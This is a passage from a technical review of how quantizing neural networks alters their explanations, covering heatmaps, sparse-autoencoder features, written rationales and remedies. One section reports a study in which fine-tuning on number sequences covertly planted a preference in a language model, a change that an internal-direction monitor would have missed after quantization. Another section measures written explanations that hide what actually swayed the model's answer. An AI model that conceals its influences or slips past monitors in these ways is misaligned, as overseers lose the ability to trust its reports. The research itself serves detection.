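The way slopes combine across layers offers a possible reason. The slope of the output $y$ with respect to the pixels $x$ is a product of the slopes of all the layers:

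$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

An error in the first layer changes $J_1$ and the activations that reach every later layer, so it can also switch neurons on or off in those layers and change $J_2$ to $J_L$. An error in the last layer changes only $J_L$. Integrated gradients uses the product of $J_1$ to $J_L$. Grad-CAM needs only the slopes after the last convolutional layer, but the feature maps it combines contain errors from all the layers before them.

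The order in which the layers were quantized could also produce this pattern. If quantizing each layer did equal damage, adding independent noise with the same variance as the original map, the correlation with the original after $k$ layers would be $1/\sqrt{1+k}$, or 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50 for the first three. The first layer would appear to lower the correlation by 0.29, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.08. Chung and colleagues always quantized the early layers first, so those layers could show the largest drops even if all layers were equally sensitive. They propose keeping the early layers at higher precision, but quantizing each layer on its own, or starting from the output, would show whether those layers really are more sensitive.

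The activation errors are also hard to compare across layers, because Chung and colleagues adjusted them for the number of activations in a layer but not for their typical size. A layer with large activations can therefore have a large error that matters little.

The 4-bit networks may also have lost much of their accuracy, but Chung and colleagues do not report it. When Nagel and colleagues tested simple rounding with 4-bit weights, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 0.12% to 54.67% and MobileNetV2's from 0.59% to 27.17%, depending on how they set the quantization ranges and whether channels shared a scale. If Chung and colleagues' networks lost a similar amount of accuracy, many of the maps would be for images on which the network's answer had also changed.

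LRP's maps changed less than those of Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, but that stability may come from LRP itself, since some of its rules hardly depend on the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues found this weak dependence in both the positive-only rule and a common variant that includes some negative contributions. LRP is also steadier when inputs are noisy. In Dombrowski and colleagues' test, which used the positive-only rule in every layer but the first, LRP maps from before and after noise was added had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.53 for integrated gradients. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) derives limits on the values in LRP maps and uses them to explain why randomizing a network's weights affects LRP so little.

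### Why compact networks are fragile

Depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single channel, may explain why the LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 changed drastically at INT8. Both networks rely on them, while VGG19, ResNet18 and DenseNet161 have none. *EfficientNet* (2019) takes B0's main building block from MobileNetV2. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that compound scaling makes B0 fragile, but they did not test this, and it is unlikely to be right because B0 is the network before any such scaling.

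Depthwise layers are a known problem for quantization because their channels can have very different ranges. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) found such differences in several layers of MobileNetV2, including the first depthwise layer. *Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) traces them to batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel by its typical spread, $\sigma$. Merging this step into the weights turns each weight $w$ into

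$$\tilde{w} = \frac{\gamma\,w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned multiplier and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. A channel that is almost always zero has a tiny spread, so its merged weights can become huge even though it carries hardly any information.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1, a useful channel has a spread of 1, and a nearly silent one has a spread of 0.01. A weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5 in the useful channel but becomes 50 in the silent one. If the two channels share an INT8 scale, the grid step is 50/127, or about 0.39. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the useful channel then become 0.39, 0.39 and 0, so its filter responds to a different pattern.

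Yun and Wong (2021), in *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?*, measured how quantization affects accuracy. With weights and activations at 8 bits, MobileNet-V1 fell from 71.04% to 3.00% on ImageNet, while VGG-19 fell from 71.00% to 64.9%. They also trained small networks that differed only in their type of convolution. Those with ordinary convolutions lost 4% to 10% of their accuracy, while those with depthwise convolutions lost 12% to 42%. Errors also built up more from layer to layer in the depthwise networks.

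Training also affects how well a network tolerates rounding. Two of the small depthwise networks differed only in the method used to set their random starting weights, yet one lost 12% of its accuracy and the other lost 42%. A single trained copy of MobileNetV2 or EfficientNet-B0 may therefore be a poor guide to how well its architecture tolerates rounding.

Unequal ranges could also be a problem for GPFQ. Zhang and colleagues use one grid step for a whole layer, based on the average of its neurons' largest weights. If Rabbi and colleagues did the same, channels with small weights would have had only a few grid values. The method can also do little to compensate in these layers, because a 3 × 3 depthwise filter has only nine weights and GPFQ's guarantee improves with the number of weights per neuron.

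None of this necessarily ruins accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, EfficientNet-B1, the next larger network in the family, lost only 0.45 points of accuracy on ImageNet with 5-bit weights. GPFQ may therefore have preserved EfficientNet-B0's answers while altering many of its filters, but no one has shown that unequal ranges caused the network's maps to change.

The other image studies give mixed support. In Rogers and colleagues' comparison, the maps changed most in the three networks with depthwise convolutions. But in Kerkouri and colleagues' experiment, INT8 changed MobileNetV2's maps less than those of ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which have no depthwise convolutions.

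A more direct test would be to quantize EfficientNet-B0 twice, once with a shared scale for each layer and once with a separate scale for each channel. Wu and colleagues found that separate scales restored the model's accuracy. If they also stabilized its maps, unequal ranges across channels would be the likely cause of the instability.

EfficientNet-B0 was more fragile than MobileNetV2 in experiments by both Rabbi and colleagues and Kerkouri and colleagues, so it may have a further weakness. *Developing efficient transfer learning strategies for robust scene recognition in mobile robotics* (2021) names two possible sources, swish and squeeze-and-excitation, which can both cause problems in quantization. Nagel and colleagues explain that swish may need extra rounding steps on some hardware, but those steps apply to activations, which Rabbi and colleagues did not round.

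Squeeze-and-excitation is the more plausible cause in their experiment. It averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to compute a multiplier for every channel, so an error in its weights can strengthen or weaken a feature everywhere in the image. Hiding a patch for LIME also changes the averages, which affects how the network processes the visible patches. The Lite versions of EfficientNet leave out squeeze-and-excitation and replace swish with a form of ReLU. Comparing how much quantization changes their maps with how much it changes the standard network's maps would show whether these components matter.

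## What happens in language models used as classifiers?

A language model works as a classifier when the prompt contains an input and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "True" or "False" for whether a comment is toxic. The answer with the highest logit becomes the label. Researchers have compared the model's internal features and its written explanations, neither of which heatmaps cover, before and after quantization. At 8 bits, the internal features barely change. At 4 bits, they can change a great deal, while the written explanations usually get slightly worse, with a few large exceptions.

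### Internal features before and after rounding

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of these features match a recognisable concept.

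Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used existing SAEs for two full-precision models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan quantized each model's weights with per-channel round-to-nearest, ran the original and quantized versions on the same Wikipedia text, and applied the same SAE to the activations of both. Each feature's score is the Pearson correlation between its activations in the original and quantized models, computed over about 500,000 tokens for Gemma. A feature "survives" if its correlation is above 0.9 and counts as "damaged" if it is below 0.5. Duan excluded features active on no more than one token in a thousand, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features.

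Using one fixed SAE avoids a serious confounder. SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features, so training a separate SAE for each model would produce different features even if the models were identical.

| Precision | Pythia-70M, survived | Gemma-2-2B, survived | Gemma-2-2B, damaged | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
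| INT7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features did not survive. The improvement recurred in five different samples of text. At INT6, perplexity rose by 4.0% when Duan split the text into short blocks but fell by 3.4% when the model could see more context.

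The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the original Gemma model predicted the text poorly. Its perplexity was 459 with short blocks and 46 with more context, and models of this size usually do far better. Rounding may have helped a model that was working badly in this setup. But the table shows that perplexity does not reliably indicate how many features have changed.

### How much change the threshold allows

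A feature that fails to survive has not necessarily disappeared. Suppose rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ to a feature whose own activations have standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The correlation between the original and the noisy feature is then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_n^2/\sigma_f^2}}$$

The correlation drops to 0.9 when the noise is about 48% as large as the feature's variation. Gemma's median correlation at INT6 is 0.903, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the survival rate considerably. Pythia's survival rate at INT6 is 80.1% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44.4% with a threshold of 0.95.

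The formula also suggests why strong features survive better. Noise of 0.3 lowers the correlation to 0.96 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but to 0.86 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their peak activation in the original model. At INT6, 5% of features survived in the quarter with the lowest peaks, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Quantization may therefore preserve a classifier's reasons better when it relies on one strong feature than when it combines many weak ones.

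To check the method, Duan compared a full-precision Pythia model with itself and got a correlation of 1 for every active feature. This rules out software errors that create spurious differences. However, identical weights and text must give identical activations, so the check can't show how far correlations fall after a harmless change. The INT8 results are a more useful baseline, since almost every feature survived in both models.

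The survival rate also depends on the layer. The 62.4% for Pythia at INT6 comes from layer 4. At layer 2 of the same rounded model, 99.95% of features survived. Errors have had more layers to build up by layer 4, although the two layers also have different SAEs. Duan measured Gemma only at layer 12.

### From features to labels

Duan's experiment used text prediction, not classification. A classifier's label depends on the activations at the end of the prompt, and perhaps on only a few of the features present there. Duan did not test which features affected the output. He notes that in an earlier study of pruned models, whether a feature survived pruning did not necessarily predict its importance.

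The fixed SAE also has a drawback, because it is fitted to the original model. If rounding shifted a concept to a slightly different direction that later layers could still use, the SAE would overstate the damage. It would also miss any feature that appeared only after quantization. Correlation, however, can understate damage because it ignores scale, so a feature that fired at half its original strength on every token would count as perfectly preserved.

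Even real damage to a component may barely change the answer, because other components can compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...". The task is close to two-class classification, with the margin between "Mary" and "John" as the score. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, find the right name and raise its logit, while others lower the logit of whichever name is already ahead.

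The researchers rounded ten of Pythia-410M's name-finding heads to 4 bits. Those heads' direct contribution to the margin fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54. Part of this compensation comes from heads that lower the leading name's score, which subtract less when its lead is smaller. The researchers deliberately used a poor quantizer, so the figures illustrate the mechanism better than they predict its size in practice.

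This is direct evidence that an answer can stay the same when the network changes how it reaches it. The repair was weaker in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model lost none of its margin, while a 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38 logits. A stable answer may therefore be weaker evidence of unchanged internal computation in a small model than in a large one.

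### Counting neurons

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on five tasks, including detecting toxic comments and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They reached the more reassuring conclusion that no change was drastic enough to discourage quantization. The share of neurons whose activations stayed close to zero on every input was almost the same at each precision.

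They also used integrated gradients to count "salient" neurons. A neuron counted if its credit for some input was more than 80% of the highest in its layer. These are their results for Llama-2-7B in the three parts of the network they examined:

| Precision | First block | Middle block | Last block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 66 | 1,198 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 8-bit | 52 | 1,209 | 18 | 1,279 |
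| 4-bit | 39 | 1,334 | 20 | 1,393 |

The total number of salient neurons differs by only one between 16 and 8 bits, but similar totals can hide changes in which neurons are salient, just as equal accuracies can hide flipped predictions. At least 14 neurons in the first block stopped being salient, and at least 13 in the other two blocks became salient. The turnover could range from this minimum to a complete replacement.

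The total number of salient neurons can change too. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, with most of the loss in the first block.

Singh and Sajjad counted salient neurons only on a set of yes-or-no questions, because the computation is expensive. Their results for toxicity and sentiment cover only accuracy, confidence and calibration. Accuracy fell by 14% on toxic comments in the 4-bit Llama-2-7B and by 17% on film reviews in the 8-bit Phi-2. So there is no evidence about the internal reasons for predictions on the two tasks that most resemble ordinary text classification.

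Singh and Sajjad's findings are compatible with Duan's. Both studies found little change at 8 bits, except in the accuracy of a few models. At 4 bits, Singh and Sajjad used NF4, a format designed for the typical distribution of a network's weights. NF4 usually does less damage than Duan's plain rounding, so the 12.4% survival rate at INT4 may be too low an estimate for the 4-bit models people deploy.

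In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron in Qwen2.5-7B by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer to factual questions, then tracked the 300 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons. After quantization, these neurons contributed less on average, with the largest decreases in the last layers.

Some of that fall was bound to happen, because the average of the top 300 by a noisy score usually drops when they are measured again. The researchers also chose question types on which quantization had lowered accuracy, so weaker support for the correct answers is unsurprising. The same measurement on questions that both versions answered correctly would be better evidence of whether quantization preserves the reasons behind predictions.

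### When the internal signal stays and the answer moves

A model's internal signal can also stay stable while its output changes. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned other copies on those numbers and asked them to name their favourite animal in one word. As controls, they fine-tuned copies on numbers from a model that had not been told to prefer pandas.

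The researchers rounded the models to 4 bits with two common methods, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. Net strength is the gap between the panda models and the controls, relative to the gap at 16 bits. Where two numbers are given together, they come from two training runs.

| Version | Probability of "panda" | Controls | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.1% and 55.8% | 17.3% | 1.00 |
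| 4-bit HQQ | 60.9% and 66.9% | 16.9% | 1.23 and 1.30 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 27.9% and 29.5% | 18.1% | 0.27 and 0.30 |

One method strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it. The arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the net strength ranged from 0.22 to 1.58.

Fine-tuning had added a consistent direction to the activations at layer 14. 4-bit HQQ preserved over 93% of this direction's strength and hardly changed its orientation. Random noise of the same size preserved the direction about as well. But the noise lowered the probability of "panda" by 1 to 22 percentage points while HQQ raised it, a difference that a monitor tracking only this direction would have missed.

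The layers that use the signal may explain part of the mismatch. Rounding only the output layer to 3 bits cut the panda probability to about 42%, although fine-tuning had not changed that layer and the base model's answers stayed the same.

The evidence is incomplete for NF4, which changed behaviour the most. Masud and Shefa report the layer-14 direction for HQQ and for noise, but for NF4 they report only that over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning survived along its original direction. That figure leaves out whatever rounding adds in other directions, so it doesn't show that the internal signal was intact.

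Ordinary classifiers may also be steadier than this example suggests, since most learn from explicit labels. When the researchers trained models on text that openly expressed the preference, net strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 across the quantizers. But those models had trained for less time, and their weights had changed by a different amount, so the type of training may not explain the steadiness.

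### Explanations the model writes

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested how quantization affects the reasons that language models state in words. It used six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and three weight-only quantization methods (GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes), with 4-bit and 8-bit versions.

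In eSNLI, one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a premise about a choir singing in a church neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis that the ceiling has cracks. The models explained their answers by writing out their reasoning and by editing the input to produce a counterfactual.

Quantization lowered the quality of explanations by up to 4.4%, their faithfulness by up to 3.9% and people's ratings of them by up to 8.5%. These are averages over many models and methods, so individual results can be much worse. The quality scores come from automatic measures, such as similarity to human-written explanations, and don't test whether an explanation accurately describes the model.

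Faithfulness tests bear more directly on whether quantization preserves a model's reasons. In one test, the researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the explanation counts as unfaithful. On average, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization, and 4.7% went the other way. The share of faithful explanations therefore fell by only about 4 percentage points, although about 13% of explanations changed category.

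More than half of the average fall in this test comes from a single model, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B. Without it, the fall would shrink from 3.4 points to about 1.6. The two papers by Wang and colleagues together give an unusually full picture of this version:

| Measure | Full precision | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eSNLI | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Faithful explanations on eSNLI, hint test | 90.0% | 41.8% |
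| Faithfulness on eSNLI, CC-SHAP | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 73.1% | 25.2% |

The quantized model was more accurate on eSNLI even though it had lost most of its factual recall, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. On the two faithfulness tests, it improved on CC-SHAP but scored lower on the hint test. CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The hint test depends partly on how easily a hint sways the model, so the quantized model may have scored lower because it followed more hints, even if it was no worse at describing its own reasoning.

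### What readers thought of them

Forty-eight people rated explanations from three Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and generally preferred the full-precision versions. The drop in the published averages seems larger than the 8.5% Wang and colleagues report, though they may have calculated it differently. Across the three models, the mean trust rating for counterfactuals fell from 3.90 at full precision to 3.16 after quantization (19%), and the rating for written reasoning fell from 3.42 to 3.05 (11%).

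These ratings measure how convincing the explanations were, not how faithful, because the raters saw only the text. Language models also scored these explanations, but none of their scores correlated significantly with the human ratings, so they could not replace the raters.

Text can also stay fluent after a model has lost the knowledge behind it. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 quantized models to use 429 rare words in sentences and to define them. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before quantization, but usually lost much less of their ability to use the words. One such model no longer recognised "dirge", a mournful song, but still wrote "we decided to take a dirge through Europe".

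Perplexity again did not distinguish models that lost many definitions from those that lost few. It rose by 47.6% in a model that lost 43.6% of its definitions and by 44.7% in one that lost only 3.6%. Most of the damage occurred at very low precision. A popular 4-bit format caused no significant loss in any model with at least a billion parameters.

### Conflicting results for counterfactuals

The two papers by Wang and colleagues conflict on whether quantization makes counterfactuals less effective. The flip rate here is the share of edited inputs that change the predicted label, which is what the edits are supposed to do. These are the rates for Qwen2.5-7B on eSNLI:

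| Version | Flip rate, 2025 paper | Flip rate, 2026 paper | Perplexity of the edited texts, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 82.0% | 64.8% | 94.34 |
| 4-bit bitsandbytes | 75.0% | 67.4% | 64.99 |
| 8-bit bitsandbytes | 74.2% | 65.4% | 88.85 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 72.0% | 68.6% | 92.39 |
| 8-bit GPTQ | 76.6% | 66.0% | 79.48 |
| AWQ | 74.4% | 67.6% | 99.97 |

Quantization lowered the rate by 5 to 10 points in the 2025 paper and raised it by 1 to 4 points in the 2026 one. The most likely reason is a change in scoring. The perplexities match to two decimal places for all 34 model versions that the papers test on eSNLI, and so do people's ratings. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had generated new counterfactuals, so they seem to have kept the old ones and scored the flips again.

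Neither paper gives a clear reason for the new scores. A general change in the definition of a flip is unlikely, because the flip rates on a second dataset, which contains news articles, are almost identical in both papers.

The full-precision flip rate for Qwen2.5-7B differed by 17 points between the two papers, possibly because they used different judges. A judge decides which label an edited text now deserves, and researchers often use a language model for this. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, found that even the best judge model's flip rates differed from people's by 22.78% on average. On SNLI, the dataset from which eSNLI derives, switching judges could change that gap by 16 points.

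All 34 of the 2026 rates lie between 61.2% and 68.8%. That range includes 66.7%, which is how often two unrelated labels would differ on a task with three equally common labels. This may be a coincidence, but the rates could contain little information about whether the edits worked. The differences between them are also small enough to be chance. The percentages mostly move in steps of 0.2, which suggests 500 examples per version, and with that many examples, sampling alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points.

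The 2025 rates leave more room for an effect to appear, but the effect varied by model. Quantization hardly changed the rate for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it for Llama3-70B from 71.4% to as much as 91.2%. Scoring the saved texts with both procedures would show which rates to trust.

Because each model wrote its own counterfactuals, even a reliable flip rate would not fully show whether quantization preserves the reasons behind predictions. Removing one word might change the original model's label, while removing a different word changes the quantized model's, and their flip rates could still be equal. Giving the original's edited texts to the quantized model, as Yahyati and colleagues did with census records, would test whether the same changes still flip the label.

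## What can be done to keep or re-check the reasons?

The most dependable remedy is to explain the quantized model itself, since that model makes the decisions. Keeping the original model's reasons is harder because most methods need further training, which PTQ is meant to avoid. The one clear exception covers language models' written explanations, not attribution maps.

### Which model should an explanation describe?

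Rabbi and colleagues recommend 8-bit quantization (INT8) if explanations should reflect what the original network learned, and accept 4-bit (INT4) if explanations only have to describe the compressed network. But the effect also depends on the network. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps lost most of their resemblance to the original network's maps at INT8, while DenseNet161's still resembled the original's at INT4.

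One reason to explain the deployed model is that people usually want to know about a decision that has already affected them. After a crash, an investigator needs to know what the software in the car responded to, not what the original, unquantized model would have responded to. Advice on how to get a different decision also has to work on the deployed model, which will make the new decision.

The case for the original is that someone has probably checked it. Doctors may have looked through its heatmaps and confirmed that it finds fractures from the bone rather than from a label in the corner of the X-ray. If the quantized model relies on other evidence, their approval no longer applies, and only a comparison with the original would reveal this. The original may also be easier to explain, because a server can run it hundreds of times and compute its gradients, while a small device may be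 unable to do either. That argument is weaker because the server could run a simulated copy of the quantized model instead.

An explanation given to an affected person should come from the deployed, quantized model. The original model should be the reference for deciding whether earlier checks still hold, but it is a good reference only if its own reasons were good. If the original relied on a label in the corner of the image and the quantized model no longer does, the change is an improvement.

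### A refused loan

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose score is above zero. Bankruptcy counts as 1 or 0, and the other factors are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. The largest weight is 7.0, so a single INT4 scale for all the weights has a grid step of 1.

| Factor | Applicant's value | Original weight | Original contribution | INT4 weight | INT4 contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
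| Recent bankruptcy | 0 | −7.0 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Debt | 1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Length of credit history | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Income | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | −1.8 | | −2.0 |

The original and INT4 models reject the applicant by a similar margin, but the main reason changes from high debt in the original to a short credit history in the INT4 model. If the lender bases its explanation on the original model, the applicant might cut the debt value from 1.0 to −0.3. The original would then approve the loan with a score of 0.02, but the INT4 model would still reject it with a score of −0.7.

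Larger models can fail in the same way as the four-weight model. Yahyati and colleagues found that about an eighth of the changes that reversed a full-precision model's decisions no longer did so after the model was quantized.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and under its official commentary these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. That wording favours taking the reasons from the deployed model. A notice can list several reasons, so this applicant would probably see both debt and credit history whichever model the lender explained. An inaccurate notice is more likely when a model uses dozens of factors and quantization changes which few are listed.

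Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

It is less clear when lenders have to comply. The amendment known as the AI Omnibus kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But it also postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category but is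 in a different chapter from the main obligations, so it may already apply, and a cautious lender would prepare explanations now.

Both laws tie the explanation to the decision, so a lender that quantizes its model should generate its reasons from the quantized version. Neither law deals with quantization specifically.

### Training the maps to match

Fine-tuning a compressed network normally rewards only correct labels. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, added a penalty for attribution maps that differ from the original network's:

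$$\text{loss} = L + \beta \sum_{j} \big\| \hat{C}_j - \hat{O}_j \big\|$$

$L$ is the usual training loss, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers every layer whose maps should match. $\hat{C}_j$ is the compressed network's map at layer $j$ and $\hat{O}_j$ is the original's, each divided by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) so that only the relative sizes of the scores matter. In the earlier bicycle example, the penalty is zero if compression halves every score in the map, and 0.63 if the frame ends up scoring higher than the wheels.

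The researchers matched Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer, for the class that the original network ranked highest. In the version shown below, they left out random channels during training to keep the compressed network from learning a superficial imitation. The last two rows use distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how good predictions are on images that can have several labels. The original VGG16 had an mAP of 91.83.

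| Compressed VGG16 | Cosine, ordinary | Cosine, matched | mAP, ordinary | mAP, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of weights pruned | 0.790 | 0.920 | 87.42 | 89.96 |
| Distilled, half the channels | 0.705 | 0.859 | 83.75 | 86.42 |
| Distilled, an eighth of the channels | 0.563 | 0.842 | 76.91 | 80.86 |

Matching improved both the maps and the predictions. The cosine similarities improved partly because the method trains for them directly. For two maps of length 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\cos\theta$ is their cosine similarity. The scores show that the training carried over to new images, but not that the maps would pass a different test.

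Park and colleagues also tested explainers that they had not used in training. They measured how well each map picked out the labelled object, comparing the original network with the smallest distilled one. Matching recovered about 93% of the drop in this score for Grad-CAM, between 73% and 77% for two other explainers, and only 50% for LRP. The improvement was therefore not limited to Grad-CAM.

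There was less damage to repair on ImageNet. After one-off pruning of 90% of the weights, matching raised the cosine from 0.925 to 0.939. The researchers suspect that ImageNet is easier because most of its images have one object in the centre.

Their main experiments covered pruning and distillation. They suggest using the same penalty for quantization but did not test it. The penalty requires fine-tuning, and the pruned network in the table went through 16 rounds of 30 passes over the training images. Fine-tuning a quantized network this way would be quantization-aware training (QAT), not PTQ.

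*Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks* (Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues, 2024) combines QAT with training on explanations. During training, the method hides the least important pixels and penalizes the network if its output changes, which encourages the network to rely on the most important ones. On two sets of small greyscale images, one of digits and one of clothing, both accuracy and the clarity of the saliency maps still declined as the number of bits fell.

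### Giving sensitive layers more bits

Mixed precision gives some layers more bits than others. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Mixed-Precision Quantization via Attribution Rank Preservation*, used attribution maps to choose the number of bits for each layer. Their search starts with a network that contains several versions of every layer, each with a different precision, and learns how much weight to give each version. The training loss combines classification error, computing cost and this penalty on the maps:

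$$\sum_{i,j}\left(M_{q,ij} - \frac{M_{f,ij}^{\,p}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{f,ij}^{\,p}}\right)^2$$

$M_q$ is the quantized network's map and $M_f$ is the full-precision network's map. The researchers noticed that networks with fewer bits concentrate their credit on fewer pixels, so they raise $M_f$ to a power $p$, which grows as the bits shrink. With $p = 2$, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling to sum to 1. The method therefore protects the ranking of the pixels but deliberately changes their shares of the credit, so it would not preserve the model's reasons by the stricter standard of keeping those shares the same.

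The method was designed to preserve accuracy with a search that takes little compute. The search took half a GPU-hour on small images, compared with 15.6 GPU-hours for a well-known earlier method. A mixed-precision ResNet18 then reached 70.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% at full precision. The main results don't measure how similar the final maps were. The network also needed up to 40 more training passes over ImageNet after the search, which could have changed its maps again.

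Chung and colleagues proposed keeping the early layers at higher precision but did not test this. In many convolutional networks, it would take little extra storage. VGG-16's first four convolutional layers hold about 0.2% of its 138 million weights, so raising them from 4 bits to 8 would add less than 0.01 bits per weight on average. Computing time would increase by a larger proportion, since early layers process large images.

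In a transformer with twelve equal blocks, giving the first two blocks 8 bits instead of 4 raises the average bit width by about 0.67 bits. *LRP-QViT* (2024) keeps the first two blocks of vision transformers at higher precision during PTQ and offsets this by using fewer bits in other layers. This shows that the approach is practical, but the paper's stated aim is to avoid losing performance, so it isn't evidence that the approach protects explanations.

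Other recent PTQ methods also assign bits according to output quality. In *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026) estimate the error that each layer adds at each precision, then lower precision step by step where the estimated harm is smallest. This avoids searching every combination of precisions, of which there are about $10^{28}$ for 36 layers with six possible precisions. They tested the method on networks that denoise or generate images.

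The same search could measure harm by the change in attribution maps. Scoring 36 layers separately at six precisions would take only 216 tests. Map change would suit the problem better than activation error, which did not predict damage to the maps in Chung and colleagues' experiment. But scoring layers separately assumes that the effects of quantizing them roughly add up, so the final network's maps would still need to be checked.

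### Explanations built into the network

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the prediction, as Angelakis did with the patch scores of the medical transformer qZACH-ViT. A device can then produce a map with each label in about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 623 for integrated gradients on the same network. Because the map comes from the deployed model, it describes that model's predictions.

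Angelakis also trained some copies to keep their maps stable. During training, each image passes through the network twice with the same weights, once with simulated rounding and once without. An additional loss penalizes differences between the two resulting maps, and between the maps from the network's two transformer blocks. To prevent this loss from harming classification, the training procedure compares the two directions in which the losses would move the weights. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the map direction:

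$$\tilde{u} = u - \frac{u \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient for classification, and $u$ is the gradient for the maps, scaled to the same length as $g_c$. If $g_c$ is (1, 0) and $u$ is (−0.6, 0.8), the first component of $u$ would undo progress on classification, so the procedure keeps only (0, 0.8). The two gradients conflicted in 45.9% of training batches on average, so training for stable maps often competes with training for accurate labels.

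Angelakis's INT8 networks closely matched the quantization-aware networks they came from, with or without this extra training. Without it, the maps' average rank correlation was 0.9939, and 95 of 321,640 labels changed. With it, the correlation was 0.9946, and 56 labels changed. The training did make the maps steadier when Angelakis added slight noise to the images.

A built-in map can still be a poor guide to what matters in the image. In the insertion test, the built-in maps scored slightly lower than random maps (0.364 against 0.376), though they did better than random maps in the deletion test. The network also mixes information between patches, so a high score in one place may depend partly on pixels elsewhere.

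### Matching the picture without the reason

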